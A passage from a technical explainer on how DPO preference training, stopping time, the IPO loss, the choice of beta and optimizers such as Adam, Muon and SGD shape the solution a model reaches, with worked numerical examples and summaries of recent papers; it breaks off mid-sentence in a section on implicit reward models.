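How long this takes depends on the new pair. Gradient descent ranks $(1, -0.8)$ correctly from the seventh step. When the better response is 4 points shorter, ranking the pair correctly takes about 1,300 steps, and when it is 8 points shorter, about 370,000. The limit ranks all of these pairs correctly, but each extra point of length difference multiplies the number of steps by about four.

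### Early and late training

The solution thus depends mainly on the average pair after a short run, and on the hardest pairs after a very long one. Longer training helps if the average pair contains a spurious feature, such as length, and a few pairs show that the judge doesn't care about it.

It can also do harm. Suppose the judge had clicked the wrong button on the short-winner pair, making its feature difference $(-1, 0.5)$. The ten pairs are still separable, and the first step still gives quality a positive weight, because the average feature difference is $(0.8, 1.85)$. But the max-margin direction is now $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so the quality weight becomes negative after about 30 steps. From then on, one wrong label in ten makes the model prefer the worse of two equally long responses.

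Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in general in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assumed Gaussian features and labels drawn from a logistic model with a constant amount of noise. If there are at least as many features as examples, the training data are separable despite the noise, and gradient descent can fit all of it. Preference data resemble this setting because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic model in which judges sometimes choose the response with the lower reward.

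They proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time learns the true probabilities as the dataset grows. If gradient descent instead runs to the limit, its probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount, and its expected loss on new data is infinite because the model becomes ever more confident about examples it misclassifies. For a broad class of problems, any solution that fits every training example also needs exponentially many examples to classify new ones nearly as well as possible, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. The best stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem proves that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

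Early stopping resembles an explicit penalty on the squared norm of $w$. Wu and colleagues found that when the stopping time and penalty strength are suitably matched, the two solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. In DPO, $w$ is the change from the reference policy's parameters, so a short run acts somewhat like a penalty for moving away from those parameters.

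Soudry and colleagues, by contrast, recommend monitoring the error rate on held-out data instead of the loss. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the data), its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theory predicts such a rise whenever the max-margin solution misclassifies some held-out example, because the loss on that example grows like $\log t$. Their advice suits CIFAR-10, which has few wrong labels, better than it suits comparisons of chatbot responses, on which judges often disagree. A DPO user also needs more than a correct ranking, because the trained policy samples from its probabilities, and these become more extreme as the parameters grow.

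### DPO in the linearized regime

The theorem concerns linear models. Sasaki and Sato applied it to DPO on real networks through the linearized regime, using the gradient features described earlier, written $\Phi_i$ for pair $i$. If the pairs are separable in these features, the change in the network's parameters tends to the L2 max-margin direction. In the continuous-time version of gradient descent, the total change is

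$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\, \Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\, dt .$$

The number $A_i$ is the weight that pair $i$ has accumulated during training. As training continues, each pair's share of the total weight converges to its share in the max-margin solution, which is zero for every pair that is not a support pair.

Sasaki and Sato argue that there are few support pairs, and prove that there are at most $\lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma^2$. $K$ is the matrix of dot products between the pairs' features, $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is its largest eigenvalue, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $u^\top\Phi_i$ under the max-margin direction $u$, scaled to norm 1. The inequality is correct, but it can't exclude any pairs because the bound is never below $n$, the total number of pairs. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of $\sum_i (v^\top \Phi_i)^2$ over all vectors $v$ of norm 1. For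 $v = u$ each of the $n$ terms is at least $\gamma^2$, so the eigenvalue is at least $n\gamma^2$. In the ten-pair example the bound is 45. The paper reports bounds of 14 and 11 for two GPT-2 models trained on 100 pairs. Under these definitions neither bound can be below 100, so the calculation must depart from them somewhere.

The max-margin solution can depend on every pair. If all the feature differences are perpendicular to one another, each pair is a support pair, because no other pair can raise its margin. In a network with billions of parameters, the feature differences from unrelated prompts may be nearly perpendicular.

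The accumulated weights are better evidence. Sasaki and Sato used 1,000 pairs for each model and measured the share of the total weight that belonged to the 10% of pairs with the most. They trained the GPT-2 models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human judgments, and the larger models on UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's judgments.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.88% (epoch 1) | 28.78% (epoch 100) | 39.57% (epoch 1,000) |
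| GPT-2 Medium | 11.02% (epoch 1) | 32.32% (epoch 100) | 43.70% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.75% (epoch 1) | 41.82% (epoch 2) | 52.48% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.23% (epoch 1) | 39.92% (epoch 2) | 43.77% (epoch 3) |

After one epoch, a tenth of the pairs had close to 10% of the weight, the share they would have if all pairs contributed equally. By the third epoch in the Llama run, a tenth of the pairs had about half the weight. The logistic loss shifts training toward the hard pairs, and in large models it does so quickly.

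### Sparse features and interference between tasks

The paper proposes two reasons why DPO, like reinforcement learning, changes only a small part of a model's parameters. The first is that there may be few support pairs. The second is that the two responses in a pair often share many tokens, especially at the beginning, and the gradients of shared tokens tend to cancel when DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the preferred one's. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative DPO feature vector were close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred response, so nothing cancels, and between 4% and 20% of the entries were close to zero.

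If the features of two tasks involve different parameters, training on one task should leave the margins of the other nearly unchanged. Sasaki and Sato tested this by training GPT-2 on pairs about helpfulness. They measured interference as the dot product of the resulting direction with the average feature vector of pairs about harmlessness. For GPT-2 Small, interference was 0.258 with DPO and 9.12 with supervised fine-tuning. Across two model sizes and two combinations of tasks, it was 11 to 35 times smaller with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

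Part of this reduction may come from scaling, because the DPO features include the factor $\beta$ and the fine-tuning features don't. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would account for a tenfold difference by itself. An average can also hide large changes in opposite directions on individual pairs. Two other measurements don't depend on the scale of the features, and both favour DPO. In GPT-2 Small, the 1% most active parameters for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by 18.9% with DPO and 54.9% with fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Medium, adding together the parameter changes from both tasks reduced performance on helpfulness by 0.027 with DPO and 0.110 with fine-tuning.

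When interference is low, training on one kind of preference is less likely to damage the model's behaviour on kinds outside the training data, but it is also less likely to teach the model anything about them. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that they assume sparse features instead of deriving them from the network's architecture, and that the cancellation may disappear when two responses share no text.

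### Do one to three epochs get near the limit?

DPO runs often last one to three epochs, which the evidence suggests is too short to get close to the max-margin solution.

In the table above, the share of the top 10% was still rising when training stopped. It grew by more than ten percentage points in the last epoch of the Llama run, and by about eleven points between epochs 100 and 1,000 in the GPT-2 runs. In a separate run on 100 pairs, GPT-2 Medium's average log-probability gap between winners and losers also more than doubled between the same epochs, from 54.0 to 128.6.

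A high share of the accumulated weight doesn't show that the direction has converged either. In the ten-pair example, the short-winner pair's share reaches 52% after about 35 steps, when the length weight is still about 70% as large as the quality weight and the direction is 35 degrees from its limit.

Training losses support the same conclusion. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF for six epochs in two configurations. The final training losses were 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. If every pair had the same margin, a loss of 0.53 would mean a margin of about 0.36 and a weight of 0.41, not far below the initial 0.5. The exponential differences in weight that the theorem depends on have hardly begun to appear at such margins. These runs trained only a small set of added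 parameters, so training all the parameters could lower the loss further in the same number of epochs.

Training for more epochs brings the run only slightly closer to the max-margin solution, because progress depends on $\log t$. If one epoch takes 1,000 steps, going from one epoch to three raises $\log t$ from 6.9 to 8.0. The max-margin theorem therefore describes the solution a typical DPO run is approaching better than the one it has reached when training stops. The solution it has reached still depends a good deal on the average feature difference, and therefore on which features most often go with preferred responses.

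### A loss with a finite target

The unlimited growth comes from the logistic loss, which always rewards a larger margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Let $h$ be the log-ratio gap of a pair, $\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$, which is the DPO margin before one multiplies it by $\beta$. The IPO loss for the pair is

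$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 ,$$

where the number $\tau$ controls how far the policy should move. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The loss is zero at the target and increases again beyond it. The motive, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, was that DPO can move too far from the reference and end at a policy that always gives the same response.

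IPO uses a squared loss, so in the linearized regime, gradient descent from the reference approaches the smallest parameter change that gives every pair a gap of exactly 5. Under DPO, the direction of the parameter change approaches that of the smallest change that gives every pair a gap of at least 5. The two solutions differ when some pairs are easy. An easy pair eventually stops influencing DPO's solution, but it continues to influence IPO's because IPO holds the pair's gap down to the target.

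In the ten-pair example no pair is easier than the others in the limit, and both methods end up ignoring length. The only weights that satisfy both $a + 2b = 5$ and $a - 0.5b = 5$ are $(5, 0)$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the average IPO loss first moves to $(1, 1.75)$, in the same direction as DPO. After a few more steps the weights are close to

$$(1, 2) + (1 - 0.975^{\,t}) \times (4, -2) .$$

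IPO's remaining error shrinks by 2.5% per step. After 200 steps its weights are about $(4.97, 0.01)$, whereas DPO's length weight is still 12% of its quality weight after a million steps. IPO also learns to reward length early in training, but it corrects this much faster than DPO.

A finite target has its own drawback, because the policy can reach it and still favour the rejected response. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one. After IPO reaches a target of 5 exactly, the rejected response is still $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected response whenever the reference favours it by more than the target.

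### How β changes the step size

So far $\beta$ has been 1. In the linearized regime a different $\beta$ multiplies every feature vector by the same number, which leaves the max-margin direction unchanged. But it greatly changes how far a run gets. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the gap $h$ is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h),$$

which equals $-\beta/2$ at the start. A tenfold smaller $\beta$ makes the first step ten times smaller, and each unit of $h$ then adds only a tenth as much to the margin, so the margins grow about a hundred times more slowly. In the ten-pair example with $\beta = 0.1$, the new pair needs about 600 steps instead of seven.

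Developers often assume that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov tested this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using plain gradient descent on small batches and a fixed learning rate (step size). At $\beta$ values of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the final KL divergence from the reference was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 per token. The smallest $\beta$ gave the smallest change because training had made little progress.

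A simple model accounts for this shape. Suppose training effectively stops when $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ falls below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Solving for the gap gives

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big) \qquad\text{for } \beta > 2\varepsilon .$$

When $\beta$ is below $2\varepsilon$, the policy stays equal to the reference policy. The gap is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\,\varepsilon$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. Kruzhilov estimated $\varepsilon$ from the same runs that the formula describes, so the good fit shows that the explanation is consistent but doesn't test it on new data.

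These differences may not show in the loss, because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $h$. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen model on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.02, halving the learning rate for the larger value. After six epochs, the validation losses, averaged over four random seeds, were 0.5210 and 0.5219, while the KL divergences were 0.814 and 0.278. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rates were 48.6% for $\beta = 0.01$ and 62.4% for $\beta = 0.02$.

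The linearized regime may explain why. In it, two runs with the same margins on every pair but a twofold difference in $\beta$ have moved in the same direction, one twice as far as the other. For small changes, KL divergence from the reference grows with the square of the distance, so it would be four times as large for the run that moved farther. The measured ratio was about three. The two policies would rank most responses alike but assign them quite different probabilities, and the one that stayed closer to the reference gave better answers.

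Adam partly masks the effect because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Kruzhilov still found that training stalled under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, when $\beta$ was very small.

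## How does the choice of optimizer change the solution?

Most developers train language models with Adam or AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, and some now use Muon, which processes the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Models trained with any of these optimizers can rank every training pair correctly, but the optimizers tend toward different solutions because the max-margin solution depends on how one measures the size of the parameters.

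### Steepest descent under different norms

Suppose a training step can have size at most one, and we want the step that lowers the loss fastest. If we measure size by the L2 norm, the best step points along $-g$, where $g$ is the gradient, as in gradient descent.

The L∞ norm of a step is its largest absolute entry, so a step of norm one can move every parameter by a full unit. The best such step moves each parameter one unit against its gradient. This is sign descent, with the step $-\text{sign}(g)$.

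The L1 norm of a step is the sum of the absolute changes to the parameters. When this sum is limited to one, the best step changes only the parameter with the largest gradient in absolute value, which is coordinate descent.

All three optimizers are forms of steepest descent, and each approaches the max-margin solution for its own norm. Earlier work proved this for yes-or-no problems like DPO's, and *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the result to problems with many classes.

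The reason is the same for every norm. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that a vector of size 1 can give to all $n$ pairs at once, and let the loss be the average of $e^{-m_i}$, which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. A small move along the max-margin vector raises every margin by at least $\gamma$ times the distance moved, so it lowers the loss at a relative rate of at least $\gamma$. The steepest step does at least as well. After small steps with a total length of $T$, the loss is therefore at most about $e^{-\gamma T}$, which requires a smallest margin of at least $\gamma T - \log n$. The parameters can't have moved further than $T$, so

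$$\frac{\text{smallest margin}}{\text{size of } w} \;\ge\; \gamma - \frac{\log n}{T}.$$

This ratio can't exceed $\gamma$, so it approaches $\gamma$ as $T$ grows. $T$ grows only like $\log t$ under gradient descent, but it grows faster under sign descent, which takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is.

### One pair, three solutions

If the winner of a single preference pair is one point better and two points longer, the feature difference is $(1,2)$ and the gradient always points along $-(1,2)$. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along $(1,2)$, sign descent along $(1,1)$ and coordinate descent along $(0,1)$. All three rank the pair correctly, and each can bring the loss as close to zero as desired by going far enough. They reach a margin of exactly 1 at the weights $(0.2, 0.4)$, $(1/3, 1/3)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, which are the smallest weights with that margin in the $\ell_2$,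 $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms, respectively.

Now let the three solutions score a new pair, in which the better response is 0.8 points shorter. Then repeat the exercise with a training winner that is two points better and one point longer, and a new pair in which the better response is 1.5 points shorter:

| Method | Direction from $(1,2)$ | Margin of $(1,-0.8)$ | Direction from $(2,1)$ | Margin of $(1,-1.5)$ |
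|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (L2) | $(1,2)$ | −0.6 | $(2,1)$ | 0.5 |
| Sign descent (L∞) | $(1,1)$ | 0.2 | $(1,1)$ | −0.5 |
| Coordinate descent (L1) | $(0,1)$ | −0.8 | $(1,0)$ | 1.0 |

In the first case only sign descent ranks the new pair correctly, and in the second only sign descent gets it wrong. Gradient descent's weights are again proportional to the feature difference, while sign descent weights both features equally. Sign descent therefore relies less on length than gradient descent does when the training responses differ more in length than in quality, and relies more on length when they differ more in quality.

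These differences depend on the units. If the developer measures length in units twice as large, the first training pair becomes $(1,1)$ and its test pair $(1,-0.4)$, and gradient descent now ranks the test pair correctly with a margin of 0.6. In general, multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its effect on the margins by $c^2$ under gradient descent, because both the feature and its learned weight grow. Under sign descent, the effect is multiplied only by $c$. In the linearized regime of a real network, the features are gradients, so their scales depend on the architecture and the starting weights, and nobody sets them directly.

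### Adam and the L∞ margin

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are numbers such as 0.9 and 0.999 (unrelated to DPO's $\beta$), and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is close to $|g|$, so the update is nearly sign descent, moving every parameter by about $\eta$ per step whatever the size of its gradient.

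Adam resembles sign descent most closely at the start of training. With the usual bias correction for its zero-initialized averages and with $\varepsilon = 0$, its first step is exactly a sign-descent step, as Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple*. On the ten quality-and-length pairs of the previous section, Adam would therefore start along $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,1.75)$ and rank the pair $(1,-0.8)$ correctly from the first step. So the choice of optimizer can affect the solution even in a DPO run that stops far from any limit.

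Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved the corresponding limit theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. The theorem covers a linear model trained on separable data using Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$. Every step is computed on the full dataset, and the learning rate decays to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Under these conditions and some milder additional assumptions, the smallest margin divided by the L∞ norm of the weights converges to its largest possible value.

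Adam also approaches its solution faster than gradient descent does. If the learning rate decays like $t^{-a}$ with $a$ below 2/3, the gap to the best margin shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-a/2}$. With $a$ just under 2/3, halving this bound takes about eight times as many steps, whereas with gradient descent the number of steps must be squared. The advantage disappears at $a = 1$, because the total step length then grows only like $\log t$, as it does for gradient descent.

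Several practical details weaken the L∞ result, the first being $\varepsilon$. Once the gradients shrink far below $\varepsilon$, every denominator in Adam's update is approximately $\varepsilon$, so Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum and approaches the L2 solution. Fan and colleagues observed the weights moving first toward the L∞ solution and later toward the L2 one, but they consider the second phase unrealistically late. In a linear model with feature differences of about 1, the gradient falls to $10^{-8}$ only when the margins reach about 18, and Kruzhilov's DPO run had a typical margin nearer 0.4. However, individual parameters in a large network can have much smaller gradients, so some may enter the second phase early.

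### Small batches, deep networks and weight decay

Small batches change the denominator of Adam's update, which is computed from $v$. Baek and colleagues studied Adam with one example per step. In full-batch training, $v$ averages the square of the mean gradient, but with single examples it averages the squares of the individual gradients, which can be large even where the mean is small.

For example, suppose two pairs with margins near zero have feature differences $(1,1)$ and $(3,-3)$, which sum to $(4,-2)$. Full-batch Adam moves along the sign of this sum, $(1,-1)$. With one pair per step and $\beta_2$ close to 1, Adam's denominator is proportional to $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}$ for both features. Dividing by it doesn't change the step's direction, so over one pass through the data the weights move roughly along $(4,-2)$, as in gradient descent.

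Baek and colleagues proved that this also holds in the limit. If all of an example's features have the same absolute value, as in these two pairs, single-example Adam converges to the L2 max-margin solution, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays at a suitable rate. On other data, it maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the dataset. In their test with ten random points in 50 dimensions, it ended closer to the L2 solution than to the L∞ one. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient instead of dividing by $\sqrt{v}$, keeps the L∞ bias at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1. Preference training normally uses batches larger than one example but smaller than the full dataset, so neither Adam theorem covers it exactly.

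Adam's implicit bias also depends on depth. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the L∞ result to networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, as long as the learning rate decays quickly. But Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *Watch Your Step* that the result fails in deep linear networks when the learning rate is constant or decays slowly. With a constant rate and more than two layers, Adam does not maximize the margin for any fixed norm.

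In this regime, the ratios between Adam's denominators settle at values that depend on the history of the run. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with a fixed step size for each parameter, and it maximizes an L2 margin that weights each parameter separately. These weights can differ between runs on the same data, so the limit depends on the starting point. For deep networks, then, Adam maximizes the L∞ margin only under some learning-rate schedules.

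AdamW adds weight decay to Adam by also subtracting $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the parameters at each step, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. This stops the parameters from growing forever. The Adam part of the step moves a parameter by at most about $\eta$, and a move of that size balances the decay when the parameter's absolute value is $1/\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues summarize a result by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on the L∞ norm. The norm is the same as for Adam, but the solution is finite.

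The bound has little effect in a short run of preference training. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, a thousand steps of weight decay shrink a parameter by about 0.001%. The decay also pulls the parameters toward zero rather than toward the reference policy. It pulls toward the reference only if developers freeze the original weights and train a small added component that starts at zero, as in LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation).

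### Muon and the spectral norm

One can write any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength, its singular value. The gradient matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;=\; 3 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;+\; 1 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values of 3 and 1. Gradient descent keeps these strengths. Muon sets both to 1, so its step is proportional to $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only the first pattern. Adam and Muon both even out the gradient, but Adam does so across individual parameters and Muon across patterns, and here the results are quite different.

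The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. An idealized Muon without momentum is steepest descent under this norm, and Fan and colleagues proved that it approaches the solution with the largest margin relative to that norm.

Computing singular values at every step takes a lot of compute, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its overall size plus a small constant, then applies a polynomial a fixed number of times, normally five, to bring the singular values close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this version ends at the ordinary L2 solution on separable linear problems. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the polynomial only multiplies it by a fixed number, so Muon becomes gradient descent.

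The example is a matrix version of the pair $(2,1)$, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The L2 solution gives the first entry twice the weight of the second, and the spectral solution weights them equally. With the constant set to zero, five rounds of Muon's usual polynomial give the first entry between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second entry's weight, so the second entry gets more weight even though it is the weaker feature. With a positive constant, the ratio of the first weight to the second eventually rises to 2, as in the L2 solution. The solution therefore depends on the approximation as well as the norm, and a short run may be far from both max-margin solutions.

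### Which optimizer copes better with a spurious feature?

The one-pair example suggests that the answer depends on the strength of the spurious feature. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found this pattern in an image classifier in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to predict the label.

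The researchers compared Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. SGD relied on the shape alone for longer. When shape and pixel disagreed on test images, the final SGD model followed the shape more often, while the Muon model followed the pixel more often. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon's best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than SGD's. SGD tends to learn strong features first, while Muon learns strong and weak features at similar speeds, so SGD does better if the strong feature is the intended one.

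This helps to explain why adaptive optimizers do better in other experiments. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam outperformed SGD on six benchmarks with spurious features, including two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. An optimizer that gives more weight to weaker features has an advantage on benchmarks built around a strong shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues caution that a bias toward simple features can also help.

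In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD and the idealized form of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly but produced networks that behaved differently on new inputs. A linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output channels, but it was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers on the other 35, because it had learned one shared representation of the numbers. The network trained with Muon had memorized each combination separately and mostly failed on new ones. The task is artificial, though, and has no preference pairs.

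### Switching optimizers between training stages

Preference training starts from weights that the pretraining optimizer shaped. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. Each model did slightly better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The Muon-pretrained model reached 0.716 with Muon and 0.739 with Adam, and the Adam-pretrained model reached 0.710 with Adam and 0.719 with Muon.

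The gap was larger when they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with Adam, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, accuracy was 59.6% for both optimizers. Qu and colleagues argue that a mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and that LoRA reduces this disruption by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model.

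A larger study found that switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning did little harm. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters using seven different mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, then fine-tuned each one with the same seven mixtures. They separated the average effect of each stage's optimizer from the effect of the combination. The average effect of the fine-tuning optimizer ranged from −0.9 to +0.7 points over six benchmarks, and scores were better with more Muon. Using the same mixture in both stages had no consistent benefit.

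The two studies' results conflict even for the same model and benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on a broad mixture of instructions, it scored 52.3% on GSM8K with Muon and 50.4% with AdamW. The conflict probably comes from the data, because both groups tuned the learning rates but Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics alone.

The two studies agree more about forgetting. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the loss on held-out pretraining text less when the optimizers matched. The combination of optimizers hardly changed the benchmark averages, but it did affect this loss, which is the closest either study comes to measuring behaviour outside the fine-tuning data.

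### SGD against AdamW in reinforcement learning

Models with similar scores can also have very different parameters. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, with the response length used in training, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8% with SGD and 55.6% with AdamW. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.6% with SGD and 46.0% with AdamW, and on code SGD was ahead by almost nine points.

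AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, while SGD changed fewer than 0.02%. Most of the difference seems to come from Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. A version of Adam without momentum changed about 14%, while SGD with momentum changed as few parameters as plain SGD did. This fits the theory, because dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps sign-like, which moves parameters with tiny gradients as far as the rest.

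Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that SGD performs about as well as Adam because Adam's denominators vary less in this kind of training. The denominators' standard deviation was about 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, and if they were all equal, dividing by them would only rescale the learning rate. But the gradients were also smaller overall, which alone lowers the standard deviation, and nearly equal denominators would not make the two optimizers change such different numbers of parameters. A simpler explanation is that many different parameter changes solve these problems about equally well. Their tests don't show whether the SGD and AdamW models also behave alike on requests that have no checkable answer.

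### DPO with AdamW and Muon

*Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) compares optimizers in preference training itself. It introduces Soren, a variant of Muon that compresses the singular values without making them equal. The experiment started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and ran DPO on UltraFeedback. These are some of the resulting scores, in percent:

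| Optimizer | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.3 | 51.1 | 30.9 | 57.6 |
| Muon | 49.6 | 55.1 | 31.7 | 59.6 |
| Soren | 49.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 61.1 |

The optimizer made a difference, but the scores don't show that it selected among equally good fits, because one run may have reached a lower preference loss than another or stayed closer to the starting model. Preference pairs about chat responses teach little academic knowledge, so the four-point gap on MMLU, which tests that knowledge, may reflect how much of it each run preserved. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, comes closest to the behaviour that preference training is supposed to improve. None of the six benchmarks measures which of two responses the trained policy favours on unfamiliar prompts.

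No published experiment appears to compare how preference-tuned models trained with different optimizers behave on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests preference-tuned models on new domains, but it used AdamW for both models. Kruzhilov notes that DPO runs of finite length can differ between optimizers, and leaves unfamiliar kinds of prompts to future work.

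To test this directly, researchers could train the same model on the same pairs with each optimizer, stop the runs at equal preference loss, and compare how the resulting models rank the responses in new pairs where features such as quality and length conflict. They would need several random seeds per optimizer to separate the optimizer's effect from seed differences like those Eisenstein and colleagues found.

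## How does the way a model computes its reward change the solution?

Two reward models trained from the same language model, with the same data, loss and optimizer, can fit the training pairs equally well and still rank new responses differently, because they compute a score from the network's internal state in different ways. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two most common kinds, explicit reward models and the implicit reward models that DPO trains.

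A language model represents the text it has read so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden representation. Let $h_{x,y}$ be the representation after the prompt $x$ and response $y$. An explicit reward model multiplies it by one trained vector $u$, so the reward is $u^\top h_{x,y}$. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the representation by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has a separate row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. The implicit reward is the sum of the changes in the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The explicit model therefore learns one vector to score every response, while the implicit model also adjusts a separate row for each token.

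In the main experiments, both kinds of model ranked more than 99.3% of their training pairs correctly. Their average training losses were below 0.04 on chat data and below 0.005 on mathematics.

### How one training step changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues calculated how a small gradient step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$. They kept the hidden representations fixed and trained only $u$ or $U$. For the explicit model, the change is

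$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y}^\top \big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g = \sigma(-m)$ is the weight of a pair with margin $m$. The new response gains reward if its representation has a larger dot product with the winner's than with the loser's. Its exact words matter only through the representation. Pretrained models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so training on "yes" can raise the reward of "certainly".

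For the implicit model, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} c_{kl}(y_w)\, h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}^\top h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \;-\; \sum_{k,l} c_{kl}(y_l)\, h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}^\top h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\Big].$$

The sums compare each token of the new response with each token of the winner and of the loser. The subscript $<k$ means the part of the response before token $k$, so the dot products measure how similar the preceding texts are. Each dot product has a token-matching coefficient. For a training response $v$, which can be the winner or the loser, it is

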